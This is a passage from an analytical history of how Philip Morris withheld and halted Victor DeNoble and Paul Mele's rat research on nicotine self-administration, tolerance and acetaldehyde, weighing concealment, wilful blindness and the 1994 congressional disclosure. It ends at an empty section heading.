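On 1 November 1977 Carolyn Levy, who worked under the psychologist William Dunn, proposed to look for nicotine withdrawal in rats. Other researchers had found that rats in withdrawal from morphine or caffeine learn to avoid a new flavour. Levy wanted to see whether rats taken off nicotine would do the same, and predicted that they would not. She acknowledged in the proposal that setting out to prove the absence of an effect is dangerous, but wrote that any difficulty in producing withdrawal "can only be interpreted as support for our position". That claim was too strong, because such an experiment can also fail if the dose is too low or the test is unsuited to the drug. Levy confirmed the proposal's wording in *Written Direct Examination of Carolyn Levy*, her testimony to the court that also heard DeNoble.

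Two days later Dunn told Thomas Osdene, the director of research, that he had approved the study. He wrote that if Levy found no withdrawal, "we will want to pursue this avenue with some vigor", but if nicotine turned out to resemble morphine and caffeine, they would want to bury the result. He added that this was why there were only two copies of the memo. SourceWatch's summary quotes only the part about burying the result, but the plan for a favourable result is just as important, because together they show that Dunn's decision to pursue or bury the work depended on how the experiment came out.

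Levy testified that she had not known of this plan and that nobody could have carried it out, because the company had procedures for preserving laboratory research. She had worked at Philip Morris for 27 years and was drawing its pension, but she may well be right that the records would have survived. Even so, Dunn could have buried the result just by keeping it inside the company.

Levy's own work on smokers was never published either. She had monitored how people inhaled from cigarettes with different amounts of tar and nicotine, and found evidence that some changed how they smoked to suit the cigarette. She testified that when she asked to publish research of this kind, the company told her not to or its manuscript review board withheld approval. She did not give the board's reasons.

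### The self-administration paper

The history of DeNoble's papers shows what managers did with results once they had them.

In autumn 1982 DeNoble asked permission to publish the experiments in which rats pressed a lever for nicotine. He said the manuscript went to Charles or Dunn and then to Osdene, and he thought it also went to other directors, the vice president for research and the legal department in New York. In January 1983 the company allowed him to send it to the journal *Psychopharmacology* and to present a poster at that year's meeting of the American Psychological Association in Anaheim, California. The journal accepted the paper after peer review and planned to print it in September.

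Charles and Osdene then told DeNoble to withdraw it. He testified that they did so in July 1983, but the Los Angeles Times put it in August. The difference matters a little because Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, sued Philip Morris on 1 August. If DeNoble's date is right, her lawsuit cannot have prompted the order, though the company already faced other claims and may have expected hers. Managers also told him he could not present the poster.

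DeNoble did not recall the particular reason they gave. He thought Charles had told him the work was sensitive, management in New York was worried about the timing, and they would try to publish it later. Herbert Barry, the journal's editor, told the Los Angeles Times that Philip Morris did not want its own scientists publishing evidence that nicotine was addictive or harmful. Barry had no part in the company's discussions, so this was probably his own inference. He also told the Deseret News that it was highly unusual for authors to withdraw a paper after a journal had accepted it.

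The ordinary reasons for holding back a paper do not fit this one well. The company's managers and the journal's reviewers had both approved it, so a serious scientific fault is unlikely. The company also promoted DeNoble on 1 August 1983, within weeks of the withdrawal. A competitor would have learned little about any product, because the experiments used plain nicotine and a well-known procedure. If the paper had contained a trade secret or a patentable idea, the managers should have objected during the internal review.

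Something other than the paper must have changed between January and the summer. The Los Angeles Times reported that DeNoble briefed top executives in New York in June 1983, which would make their reaction a likely cause. In court, however, he said the briefing was in the second half of 1982, before the company approved the paper. The growing number of lawsuits is another possible cause. In the draft report in SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only*, the company's outside lawyers say that a finding by DeNoble and his colleagues "serves to strengthen the adverse case of cigarette smoking as an addiction". The report shows how lawyers expected the research to affect a trial, but not that a lawyer asked for the withdrawal.

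DeNoble and Mele tried to publish the self-administration work again in 1986 and had to withdraw it a second time. The Los Angeles Times described this as the 1983 paper resubmitted, but its earlier report, *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says*, called it another manuscript, based partly on the Richmond work. There were probably two versions. One, with the company psychologist Frank Ryan as third author, dealt with the dose and the number of presses. The other, by DeNoble and Mele alone, also covered the blocking drugs. *Psychopharmacology* accepted this second version in 1986 but did not print it until 2006.

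### Which results the company let out

Philip Morris did not stop everything. These are the laboratory's main studies and what became of them:

| Study | Philip Morris's decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The prostration reaction to nicotine | Allowed publication | Appeared in 1981 |
| Nicotine placed in the brain, and its effect on pressing for food | Evidently allowed publication | Appeared in *Psychopharmacology* in 1982 |
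| Brain sites behind the prostration reaction | Refused | In press in 1986, too late for the authors to recall it |
| Rats pressing a lever for nicotine | Approved in January 1983, then reversed | Withdrawn in 1983 and 1986, printed in 2006 |
| Tolerance to nicotine | Refused | Conference talk in April 1986 |
| No change in behaviour when nicotine stopped | Encouraged publication | Possibly a conference abstract in 1982 |
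| Nicotine combined with acetaldehyde | Treated as highly confidential | Still unpublished, to DeNoble's knowledge, when he testified |

The only study that DeNoble says the company encouraged him to publish examined what happened when rats stopped getting nicotine. In his promotion memo of March 1983, Charles introduced the result with the words "Most important for PM and the industry". DeNoble testified that Philip Morris wanted evidence that nicotine was not addictive, and that withdrawal symptoms were then a classic sign of drug dependence. Charles's enthusiasm fits what Dunn wrote in his 1977 memo, although there is no evidence that Charles had read it.

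In both the tolerance study and the withdrawal study, researchers gave rats nicotine repeatedly and measured how well the animals kept pressing a lever. Neither study had an obvious use in a product. But tolerance counted as evidence for dependence, whereas the absence of withdrawal counted against it. DeNoble and Mele asked to publish the tolerance results, and the company refused. DeNoble acknowledged that other researchers had already shown tolerance to nicotine, but he thought Mele's experiment was very strong. The two studies differed mainly in the direction of the result, so comparing them comes about as close as real cases can to the test of the opposite result.

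Selective permission to publish can mislead readers even when every published paper is accurate. Someone who read only the studies that Philip Morris was willing to release could have learned that nicotine makes rats lie down and that stopping it does not disrupt their work, but not that rats become tolerant to nicotine or press a lever to get it.

The brain-sites paper fits this pattern less well. It would have done little to show that smoking is addictive, and it might have helped a competitor developing nicotine analogues by showing which part of the brain was responsible for the prostration reaction. Trade secrecy is therefore a more believable reason for withholding this paper than for withholding the self-administration paper, though the company had already let the laboratory publish a description of the reaction.

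There was a stronger case for treating the acetaldehyde work as a trade secret, because executives had discussed using the best ratio in a new product. DeNoble did not try to publish it. But his superiors also told him they did not want outsiders to misinterpret the work if it got out. When a company has both a commercial and a legal reason to keep a result secret, its conduct may not show which one mattered more.

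### The confidentiality agreement and the 1986 letters

When they joined Philip Morris, DeNoble and Mele each signed an agreement to get permission before disclosing their research. DeNoble's required the company's express permission and covered research from his whole time there. It had no end date, so it still applied after the laboratory closed and he moved to Ayerst Laboratories in New Jersey.

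In March 1985 DeNoble sent Osdene a note asking for permission to publish, then telephoned him. Osdene refused in May. Early in 1986 DeNoble and Mele sent the brain-sites and self-administration papers to *Psychopharmacology* without permission. DeNoble told the court that drug companies often hold back work on a product or wait for patents, and he did not object to that. But he thought Philip Morris was blocking these papers "simply because the company didn't like what it said". He also believed that nobody else was close to doing this kind of research.

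That April, DeNoble and Mele presented the tolerance results at a meeting of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology in St. Louis. On 23 April, Eric Taussig, an assistant general counsel at Philip Morris, wrote to DeNoble at his new workplace, calling the talk a breach of the agreement and telling him to comply in future. DeNoble was afraid, but when nothing more happened, he and Mele "tested the waters again", as he put it. In August they spoke about the brain-sites work at the American Psychological Association's meeting in Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times, Philip Morris sent Frank Ryan, who had worked with both men, to photograph them. Afterwards the three went out for supper and beer.

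Taussig's second letter, dated 10 September, came by certified mail and was more threatening. It repeated that DeNoble needed permission and warned that any further breach "will result in action being taken". DeNoble telephoned him and told him that two more papers were already with the journal. Taussig was furious. According to the Los Angeles Times, he told them to withdraw the self-administration paper.

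DeNoble then called Barry. The brain-sites paper had already gone to press, so they could not stop it. The self-administration paper had not reached the proof stage, and its authors withdrew it. So the paper with less bearing on addiction came out in 1986 and the more important one did not, this time because of the journal's printing schedule.

No court ever decided whether Philip Morris could enforce the agreement against research of this kind. "I got scared, bottom line," DeNoble told the Los Angeles Times. He and Mele knew they could not afford the legal bills, and DeNoble expected the company to keep him in court for a long time.

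### Philip Morris's defence

When Congress released the paper in 1994, Philip Morris denied in a statement that it had suppressed the research. The company said it had never sought an injunction against publication and that employers in virtually every industry review their scientists' papers first. It said it knew of one instance in which DeNoble had skipped this review, and that it had told him not to publish until he completed it. It also said there were five publications based on his nicotine research at Philip Morris.

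Much of this is accurate, but it leaves out the most important facts. DeNoble did skip the review in 1986, but only after he had asked for permission the year before and Osdene had refused. The 1983 self-administration paper had passed the review. The company did not need an injunction because its letters were enough. The five publications prove that the company had no general ban on publishing, but they cannot show whether it chose which results to publish according to what it wanted people to believe.

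Philip Morris also denied that its research had found nicotine to be addictive. It had a better case for this denial, because lever pressing alone does not establish addiction. The Deseret News overstated the findings when it reported that the company's researchers had reached the Surgeon General's conclusion five years before he did.

Philip Morris also had the stronger position on ownership. Henry Waxman, the congressman who released the paper and a leading critic of the industry, said the company owned the research because it owned the laboratory and employed the researchers. He thought it probably had no legal duty to publish the study, only a moral one. This is a significant concession from an opponent, but it does not settle whether the company could keep publicly denying that smoking was addictive while withholding evidence to the contrary.

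### What withholding cost

The missing paper may have affected the Cipollone lawsuit. In 1988 the jury awarded $400,000 against Liggett, the first verdict against a tobacco company, but an appeals court later overturned it. The jury cleared Philip Morris and Lorillard. Jurors doubted that Cipollone was addicted and did not believe that the companies had deliberately concealed information about nicotine addiction. Cynthia Walters, one of the family's lawyers, told the Los Angeles Times that any additional information showing that smoking was addictive would have helped.

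The paper might not have helped the jury much in deciding whether Cipollone herself was too hooked to stop smoking, because experiments on rats are weak evidence about one woman. It was more relevant to the charge of concealment. If Philip Morris had let the journal print it in September 1983, the family's lawyers could have cited the findings but could not have accused the company of hiding them. If they had learned that managers had ordered DeNoble to withdraw an accepted paper, they could have shown the jury a concrete example of concealment, so the withdrawal protected Philip Morris only as long as it stayed secret.

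The harm to science is easier to trace, but also easy to exaggerate. Jack Henningfield of the National Institute on Drug Abuse told the Deseret News that the withdrawal had set the field back at least six years, until Canadian researchers did similar work. He probably meant a 1989 paper by Corrigall and Coen, which reported that rats would reliably press a lever for nicotine in sessions of limited length.

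But the idea that animals will take nicotine was not new in 1983. Besides the earlier rat papers, *Science* had published a 1981 study of monkeys that persistently pressed a lever for intravenous nicotine. The Deseret News reported that experts said DeNoble's paper would have been the first and best of its kind. It could have been first only in a narrow sense, because its main advance was to do without food. Still, that would have given other laboratories a cleaner way to study nicotine in a cheap animal.

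Six years is therefore probably closer to the longest delay the withdrawal could have caused than to the shortest. The figure is based on the assumptions that other laboratories would have taken up the method soon after reading about it and that none could have developed it independently in the meantime. Henningfield also knew of the result, because DeNoble had sent him a draft for comments, and he learned in 1983 that the company had stopped the paper. Other researchers, however, could not examine the experiment or build on it. The Surgeon General concluded in 1988 that nicotine was addictive without the published paper, and nobody can say whether publication would have led to that conclusion sooner.

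The loss may have been greater with acetaldehyde, because outside researchers had much less research to build on. DeNoble knew of no published work on how acetaldehyde interacts with nicotine, and the study that found a related effect in adolescent rats appeared in 2005, more than twenty years after he described his results to executives in Richmond.

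## Ending inquiry: why the laboratory was closed

When a company withholds a result, a lawsuit or a congressional hearing can still bring it out years later. On 5 April 1984 Philip Morris went further and ordered its rat laboratory to stop experiments that were still running, so there are no results from them to publish. Stopping research is harder to judge than withholding results, because nobody knows what the experiments would have found, and companies also stop research for ordinary reasons such as cost. Whether the managers were to blame depends on what they already knew and what they were trying to avoid.

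### Knowing, avoiding and failing to check

An executive commits concealment if he hides a fact he knows, and negligence if he doesn't know it but a careful person in his position would have found out. The law firm Day Pitney quotes the US Supreme Court's description of a negligent defendant as one who "should have known of a similar risk but, in fact, did not".

Wilful blindness lies between the two. The Supreme Court set out a two-part test for it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it, as Rantanen (2011) explains on a patent-law website. Pentalpha, a company that had copied a fryer made by the French firm SEB, asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents. It did not tell him that the fryer was a copy, and he missed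 SEB's patent. The Court decided that a jury could find that Pentalpha met both parts of the test.

A lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard partly because it did not require active efforts to avoid knowing, according to the National Law Review's *Turning Blind Eye to Critical Facts Leads to Induced Infringement*. An executive who suspects a problem but never gets round to asking about it is therefore not wilfully blind, though he may be reckless or negligent. In the decision, published on FindLaw, the Court describes its test for wilful blindness as deliberately narrower than recklessness or negligence.

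Strategic ignorance is a looser term, more common in social science than in law. It covers anyone who avoids information because having it would hurt them, even if they aren't sure what it would show. A manager who cancels a study because any result could cause trouble in court is strategically ignorant, but he is wilfully blind only if he also thinks a bad result is likely.

Courts use wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge, so the concept is unnecessary when a defendant plainly knew. Philip Morris knew a good deal. Besides the 1969 board presentation, the Congressional Record quotes a November 1974 report that compared the effects of stopping smoking to withdrawal from habituating drugs. Osdene approved the report and sent it to his superiors, so he could not have been blind to its contents. But the rat experiments dealt with narrower questions, and managers could have known the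 answers to some questions while avoiding the answers to others.

### From the New York briefing to the November tour

DeNoble flew to New York with Osdene, Charles, Dunn and another superior, Bob Pages, to present the laboratory's work at headquarters. DeNoble testified that he got only one question. Ross Millhiser, whom he remembered as either the president or the chief executive of Philip Morris USA, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever to get nicotine". DeNoble told the Los Angeles Times that he replied, "I have no idea." An associate thought the meeting had gone well, but DeNoble had not been able to read the executives.

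Millhiser's question sounds like a threat, but he may have wanted a commercial reason for the work. Either way, he understood that the rat experiments were a risk to the company. The executives were not avoiding the facts, since they brought the scientists to headquarters and listened to them.

The briefing took place either in the second half of 1982, as DeNoble testified, or in June 1983, as the Los Angeles Times reported. His testimony also allows for the later date, because the government's lawyer referred to a report DeNoble had made in New York in mid-1983, and he answered without correcting the date. He may have made two trips, or one that he had trouble dating. In either case, the laboratory stayed open for at least nine months after the briefing.

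After the briefing, several lawyers arrived in Richmond and began to review and copy all the laboratory's documents. DeNoble testified that they came in early 1983 and stayed for about six months. Charles and Osdene told him the industry was under threat of litigation. According to the Los Angeles Times, he also heard that the data could be dangerous to the company.

A company that expects lawsuits needs to know what is in its files, so the review was not sinister in itself. The lawyers spent months finding out exactly what the scientists had done, so Philip Morris could not plausibly claim afterwards that its legal staff had been unaware of the research.

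In September 1983 Charles and Osdene discussed moving the work out of the Richmond research centre because, they said, the acetaldehyde work was sensitive. They considered setting DeNoble and Mele up at a university, sending them to a company laboratory in Lausanne, Switzerland, or firing them and then hiring them as contractors with their own laboratory in Richmond.

These plans, none of which went ahead, would have left the company freer to disavow the results, according to the Los Angeles Times. That explains the plans better than secrecy alone, because more outsiders could have learned about the research at a university or an independent laboratory. Managers still wanted the research to continue, so they were not trying to stay ignorant. They apparently wanted to know the results while remaining able to disavow them, which would have been a preparation for concealment.

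#### The interrupted answer

In November 1983 Shep Pollack, whom DeNoble believed to be the president of Philip Morris USA, toured the laboratory with Fred Newman, a senior company lawyer. DeNoble and Mele had arranged for Pollack to watch rats press a lever for nicotine. DeNoble testified that Pollack asked, "Does this mean that it's addicting?" Before DeNoble could reply, Newman told him not to answer.

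Newman then asked whether a government agency would use the same procedure to demonstrate addiction. DeNoble told him the National Institute on Drug Abuse would use exactly that procedure to demonstrate abuse liability. "Dammit, you've made us into a pharmaceutical company!" Newman said, and all but pulled Pollack out of the room.

This is a weaker example of wilful blindness than it first looks. Newman, a lawyer, stopped Pollack, an executive, from hearing the answer to Pollack's question, but Newman's own question was at least as dangerous and he let DeNoble answer it. Pollack had also attended the January 1982 meeting where DeNoble presented the nicotine and acetaldehyde results, so he already knew something about the experiments and missed only a scientist's opinion on whether they showed addiction. A full answer might even have reassured him, because DeNoble had written memos explaining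 that lever pressing alone does not show addiction.

Newman probably cared less about what Pollack knew than about what DeNoble said to him. If a company scientist told the president that nicotine was addictive, a plaintiff's lawyer could later ask both men about the conversation under oath. On this reading, Newman was protecting the company's ability to deny that it knew, which is closer to concealment than to blindness. Pollack would meet the second part of the legal test, deliberate action to stay ignorant, only if he had arranged the interruption or later deliberately avoided asking again. DeNoble's account gives no sign of either.

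#### The reviews written "as if" by an outsider

Osdene, Dunn and Charles also asked DeNoble to review articles and statements by independent health bodies that had concluded that smoking was addictive. They told him to write as if he were at a university and had no inside information from the industry, and they did not want the reviews to include anything from the research centre. The reviews would help to prepare a spokesman if Philip Morris ever had to respond in public.

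All four men involved in this request knew about the laboratory's results, so none of them was wilfully blind. But if the spokesman knew only what was in the review, he could sincerely tell the public that the evidence for addiction was weak. Similarly, Pentalpha's lawyer could give a favourable opinion only because his client had left out the most important fact.

The reviews also have a possible innocent explanation. A company may reasonably want to judge a public report on public evidence, and may not want trade secrets in a briefing paper. Whether the reviews helped conceal evidence depends on how Philip Morris used them. If a spokesman had relied on one to deny that any good evidence existed, the company would have misled people even if he believed what he said. DeNoble did not describe this happening.

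### The closure on 5 April 1984

The work continued after the November tour, and in January 1984 DeNoble received instructions to expand the laboratory. At three in the afternoon on 5 April, Charles called DeNoble to his office and praised his work for the company. According to the Los Angeles Times, DeNoble thought he was about to get another promotion.

Instead, Charles told him that Philip Morris was discontinuing animal research immediately. He ordered DeNoble to turn off the equipment, end the experiments and kill all the animals. DeNoble killed the rats. By the next day, the company had deactivated the researchers' passes.

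DeNoble could stay in a much lower position, where Charles told him he would basically be a janitor. He could also take a cash settlement and leave, or remain on the payroll while he looked for another job. He chose the last option, and the company gave him and Mele offices across the river, in a building where they may have been the only people. Philip Morris had offered DeNoble a way to stay, though few scientists would have taken it, so SourceWatch's description of both men as fired because of their research is too simple.

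The following week, the company called him back because nobody else had the combination to a safe that held controlled substances. In the laboratory he found only a few tables and some cut wires sticking out of the ceiling. The equipment, cages, animals and data were gone.

DeNoble's formal reports had gone to the company's central files, and the lawyers had copied the laboratory's documents, so the closure does not prove that Philip Morris destroyed the results. But the unfinished experiments were lost, and anyone resuming them would have had to operate on and train new animals.

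Managers had already received the results on self-administration and tolerance, so closing the laboratory could not keep them ignorant of either. Withholding those results from the public was concealment if the information was not available elsewhere. The cigarette companies later argued in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that no credible evidence showed them hiding anything about nicotine that the government and health authorities did not know. This defence is reasonable for the general finding that rats will take nicotine, which other researchers had published. It is weaker for the acetaldehyde results, because DeNoble knew of no comparable research outside the company.

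The laboratory had not finished studying acetaldehyde and had only a preliminary answer on the best ratio of acetaldehyde to nicotine. Managers had good reason to expect more evidence that the two substances reinforced each other, since the laboratory's reports for both 1982 and 1983 described the effect. They may therefore have met the first part of the test for wilful blindness. Whether they met the second part depends on why they closed the laboratory. Closing it to avoid more such evidence would be wilful blindness, while closing it because they had lost interest in the product would be an ordinary decision to end research.

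### Was it closed because of what it found?

Many accounts of the episode take it for granted that Philip Morris closed the laboratory because of its findings. That claim requires four things to be true:

1. The laboratory produced findings that could hurt Philip Morris in court.
2. The people who decided to close it knew about those findings.
3. They considered the findings a threat before 5 April 1984.
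4. They would have kept the laboratory open if its findings had been harmless.

The findings almost certainly could have hurt the company. Patrick Sirridge, a lawyer at its outside firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, wrote in a draft analysis excerpted by SourceWatch that the evidence of tolerance had "undesirable implications for smoking and health litigation". The industry argued that tolerance was a classic criterion for addiction and that nobody had demonstrated it for nicotine. Mele's results in rats contradicted the second claim. The industry could have dropped tolerance from its definition of addiction, but it would then have lost one of its arguments for calling smoking a habit rather than an addiction.

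Sirridge worried about a second result. He explained that the theory that smoking is an addiction holds that the amount of nicotine in the blood influences how much people smoke, and he found the study by DeNoble and his colleagues consistent with this. He was probably thinking of the experiment in which rats gave themselves less nicotine when they also received some without pressing a lever.

It is also likely, though not certain, that whoever decided to close the laboratory knew about its findings. DeNoble heard of the closure from Charles and did not name anyone above Charles who had ordered it. But Millhiser had heard the presentation in New York, Pollack and Newman had seen the rats, and New York management received the laboratory's annual reports.

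The evidence that executives felt threatened before the closure comes mostly from DeNoble's memories of Millhiser's question, Newman's outburst and the lawyers' visit. Sirridge's analysis would be independent support if it were dated, but the archive's entry has only zeros in place of a date. He could have written it in 1983, when the lawyers were copying the laboratory's records, or as late as 1986, when DeNoble and Mele gave their talk on tolerance. The analysis therefore shows what a company lawyer thought of the research, but not that anyone at Philip Morris had read his opinion before closing the laboratory.

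The Tobacco Institute memo of September 1980 is better evidence of an early fear. In it, the same law firm warned that addiction was a potent weapon for plaintiffs. DeNoble had been at Philip Morris for only five months, so the fear predated most of his results. But the company let him work for another three and a half years, which is a difficulty for the claim.

The hardest thing to establish is how managers would have responded to harmless findings. They had encouraged DeNoble to publish the one result that seemed to count against physical dependence, which suggests that executives at headquarters would have supported a laboratory that produced mostly such results. But New York executives had known about some of the unwelcome results since January 1982, and managers still wanted the research to continue in September 1983 and to expand in January 1984. A company that had already decided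 to close the laboratory over those results would have had no reason to expand it.

The sudden reversal may have happened because research managers and lawyers wanted different things. The Los Angeles Times reports that tobacco company scientists and lawyers did not always agree about safer cigarettes. Managers in Richmond may have ordered the expansion while people in New York were still deciding whether to allow the work at all. This is a guess, and DeNoble did not say who told him to expand.

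### Other explanations for the closure

DeNoble was reportedly given two different reasons for the closure. According to the July 1994 Los Angeles Times article, he was told it was "strictly a business decision", though the newspaper doesn't put the phrase in quotation marks, so the wording may be the reporter's. In his testimony some ten years later, he said he was told that "the work we were doing was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation". Charles or someone else may have given him both reasons, perhaps on different occasions. But the second is much more damaging to Philip Morris, and DeNoble gave it in a lawsuit against the company after years of helping its opponents.

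The two reasons are compatible. Avoiding an expensive verdict is a business decision, and a manager who wanted to avoid one might prefer the vaguer phrase. "Business decision" is a different explanation only if it means that the research no longer seemed likely to make money. This is possible, because the work had a commercial purpose from the beginning. The Congressional Record quotes a plan for 1979 that justified the behavioural research by its value for new and improved smoking products. By 1984 the laboratory had found one promising nicotine analogue, but a cigarette that used it was probably still years away.

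DeNoble saw the closure as proof that Philip Morris was not committed to a safer product, because it had dropped research that was making progress. In their 2005 brief, the companies replied that manufacturers had spent enormous sums on less hazardous cigarettes over several decades. This spending is evidence of interest in such products, but it does not explain why this project ended. Poor commercial prospects are also hard to reconcile with the order to expand the laboratory in January and the decision to kill trained animals in the middle of experiments. A company that only wanted to save money could have waited a few weeks for the results.

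A shortage of analogues is an even weaker explanation for the closure. It could have slowed the search for a substitute, but the laboratory was also studying nicotine and acetaldehyde, and that work did not require new molecules from the company's chemists. Philip Morris employed those chemists too, so the shortage may have arisen because managers were losing interest in the analogues, rather than because of an obstacle they could not remove.

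Charles explained the closure on 5 April by saying that the company was discontinuing animal research. In Richmond this was almost the same as closing DeNoble's laboratory, because "Nobody else had animals," as DeNoble put it in Salon. Charles did not say why the company was ending the research. Managers had considered moving the experiments to Switzerland only seven months earlier, so they do not seem to have objected to animal experiments as such.

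Cigarette companies may have had a shared reason to avoid animal research. In the lawsuit in which DeNoble testified, the government alleged that the companies had a "Gentlemen's Agreement" not to test their commercial products on live animals in their own laboratories. The companies argued in their post-trial brief that the evidence did not support the government's account of an improper agreement. If the agreement existed, closing the laboratory might have brought Philip Morris back into line with its competitors. But DeNoble tested chemicals, not finished cigarettes, and Philip Morris had been willing to build the laboratory in 1980.

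Fear of litigation is the most convincing explanation, but the company could have feared either what the laboratory had found or having such a laboratory at all. Whatever the rat experiments showed, a plaintiff could have argued that a company looking for a substitute for nicotine must believe that nicotine is harmful and that smokers need it. Newman's remark about a pharmaceutical company fits the second possibility well, because he made it after learning which test the laboratory used, not after hearing a new result. The reason DeNoble remembered fits both, since "the work we were doing" could mean either the findings or the research itself.

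The growing number of lawsuits helps explain why a risk that Philip Morris had accepted in 1980 became unacceptable by 1984, but not why the company changed course between January and April of that year. Managers probably closed the laboratory mainly to protect the company in court, and the results on self-administration and tolerance probably made the legal risk seem greater. The evidence does not show that harmless results would have saved the laboratory. A memo by whoever made the decision might settle this, but neither DeNoble's testimony nor the press coverage identifies such a memo.

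## How the work became public in 1994, and how far the testimony holds

After Philip Morris's second warning letter in September 1986, DeNoble and Mele gave up trying to publish. By 1994 DeNoble was a behaviour analyst for the state of Delaware, and Mele worked at a military radiobiology institute in Maryland. The story came out partly because Jack Henningfield had known since 1983 that the company had stopped the self-administration paper. DeNoble had sent him a draft.

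### How Congress found out

The company's confidentiality agreement did not bind Henningfield. He cited the manuscript in a 1984 literature review, according to testimony by William Campbell, the president of Philip Morris USA, in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. So other researchers could have learned that the paper existed ten years before Congress did.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had meanwhile begun an inquiry into cigarettes. David Kessler, its commissioner from late 1990 to early 1997, described it in *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler* (2004). When an employee first suggested regulating tobacco, Kessler looked at him "as if he were crazy". At a later briefing, some officials called the idea a fool's errand or political suicide because they expected the industry to target the agency's budget. Kessler still let a small group work on it informally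 in 1992 and 1993.

The group needed evidence of what cigarette companies intended. Federal law defined a drug partly as an article "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", so the FDA had to show both that nicotine acted on the brain and that the companies sold it for that effect. Evidence that a company laboratory had measured how rewarding nicotine was would be very useful.

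On 25 February 1994 Kessler sent a letter answering petitions that asked the FDA to regulate some cigarettes as drugs. Within days, members of Congress asked him to testify about the companies' intentions, and he opened a formal investigation on 28 February. ABC had reported that month that manufacturers artificially raised nicotine levels. Philip Morris denied this and sued the network for $10 billion.

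In March, according to the Los Angeles Times, Kessler mentioned a rumour that a tobacco company had tested nicotine self-administration in rats. Henningfield remembered the withdrawn paper and told Kessler about it. This was lucky, but Henningfield ran clinical pharmacology at the National Institute on Drug Abuse, so an official investigating nicotine was likely to consult him.

The FDA may also have reached DeNoble by another route. He testified that its investigators contacted him in about February 1994, and that he told them he had signed a secrecy agreement. If he remembered the month correctly, they had found him before Henningfield spoke to Kessler. But he gave only an approximate date, and an error of a few weeks would make his account fit the newspaper's order of events.

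On 25 March Kessler told Henry Waxman's House subcommittee on health and the environment that a company had suppressed such research in 1983, and gave the subcommittee the manuscript. On 31 March Waxman released copies, along with a letter in which the journal's editor, Herbert Barry, implied that Philip Morris had intervened to stop publication. Waxman announced that he would ask the heads of seven tobacco companies to testify. Ron Wyden, another subcommittee member, said he would support subpoenas if they refused, according to the Los Angeles Times.

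From this point the disclosure depended much less on luck. DeNoble met Waxman's staff in March and Kessler in early April. The subcommittee asked Philip Morris to waive the confidentiality agreement that had kept two scientists quiet for years, and the company agreed. It may have decided that, with the paper already public, it had little left to protect, and that silencing the scientists would look worse than anything they might say. The agreement was also much less useful against a congressional committee that could issue subpoenas.

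### The executives' testimony of 14 April

Two weeks before DeNoble and Mele appeared, the seven executives testified under oath. Campbell argued that nicotine was in cigarettes because it occurs naturally in tobacco, and that it added to their taste and the pleasure of smoking. He denied that this made smoking an addiction, saying that smoking did not intoxicate anyone and that more than 40 million Americans had quit, 90 per cent of them without outside help. He compared nicotine to the caffeine in coffee. The Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* quotes him telling the subcommittee, "I'm a smoker and I'm not a drug addict".

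Whether these statements were honest depends partly on what Campbell meant by addiction, and he was free to define it narrowly. His point about taste is harder to reconcile with the company's research. DeNoble had read the analogue programme's reports back to about 1970, and he did not think he had ever seen a Philip Morris document on nicotine research that mentioned taste.

Campbell also replied to the charge of suppression, in more detail than the company's statement of 31 March:

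- The scientist had published two full papers and five abstracts on related questions, one of them in 1982.
- The manuscript presented some evidence that rats will take nicotine and that it is a weak reinforcer, but did not conclude that nicotine is addictive. It stated that stopping prolonged access to nicotine did not produce physiological dependency.
- The scientist later placed nicotine among non-addictive reinforcers "such as saccharin and water".
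- Other researchers had already shown that nicotine is a reinforcer. The Surgeon General's 1988 report dated the conclusive evidence to 1981.

Much of Campbell's defense is fair. The manuscript did not state that nicotine is addictive, and critics of Kessler and Henningfield were entitled to point this out. But that point answers only the charge that a company scientist had concluded nicotine was addictive, not the charge that the company had suppressed his research. Campbell's prepared statement did not explain why managers had approved the paper and then ordered its withdrawal. The order is more puzzling if, as he said, the paper only confirmed what others had published, because the company would then have had little scientific reason to stop it.

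The statement also shows that Campbell knew about the rat experiments when he testified in April 1994. Ignorance of them therefore cannot explain his denial that nicotine was addictive, even if he had not known about them in 1983.

Campbell also testified that Philip Morris "does not manipulate nor independently control" the nicotine in its cigarettes. An FDA laboratory in St. Louis found that the tobacco in regular Merit cigarettes was 1.46 per cent nicotine, compared with 1.67 per cent in the light version and 1.99 per cent in Merit Ultima, the lightest. Campbell had explained that light cigarettes have more nicotine relative to tar because filters remove tar more efficiently. That might be true of the smoke, but a filter cannot increase the nicotine in the tobacco. The companies later confirmed to the FDA that they controlled nicotine levels largely by blending different leaves. Campbell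 could still say that Ultima smokers got far less nicotine overall, but his denial of any control was not believable.

#### The promise to hand over animal research

Several subcommittee members pressed the executives, who reluctantly agreed to hand over all their animal research, including notes and internal memos. When James Johnston of R. J. Reynolds tried to hold back material containing trade secrets, the subcommittee threatened him with a subpoena. Campbell called the session "theater bordering on circus".

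In *Tobacco and America's Youth*, a speech to the House in July 1995, Waxman (1995) reported that he had written to Philip Morris on 29 June 1994 for its documents on nicotine manipulation, and that the company had refused to provide nearly all of them. By the time of the speech, he no longer led the subcommittee, and Congress had apparently stopped investigating the industry. He could not call company witnesses to answer his questions, but he could still put company documents into the Congressional Record.

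### DeNoble and Mele before the subcommittee

Before DeNoble and Mele testified on 28 April, Wyden told the hearing that when tobacco research hurts the industry, "the investigators and their data are buttoned up tight." The two men described the experiments, the closure of the laboratory and the company's efforts to stop them from publishing. DeNoble also mentioned the proposal to keep them on as contractors.

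Their evidence did not fully support some of the claims that politicians and campaigners made about it. On 31 March, Waxman had said that Philip Morris had known for years that nicotine helped prevent smokers from quitting, but the rat experiments did not test whether smokers could quit. DeNoble's later testimony was more careful about addiction and about whether Philip Morris had ever used his results in a cigarette.

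Mele told the Los Angeles Times that the hearing was a good way to let other scientists know what had happened. He said he and DeNoble "weren't interested in being on a soapbox" or in making the company look bad. DeNoble became more involved. He gave the FDA an affidavit in 1994, worked with Kessler, and advised Vice President Al Gore in 1997 when the White House was considering a proposed settlement with the industry.

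### Had DeNoble changed his mind?

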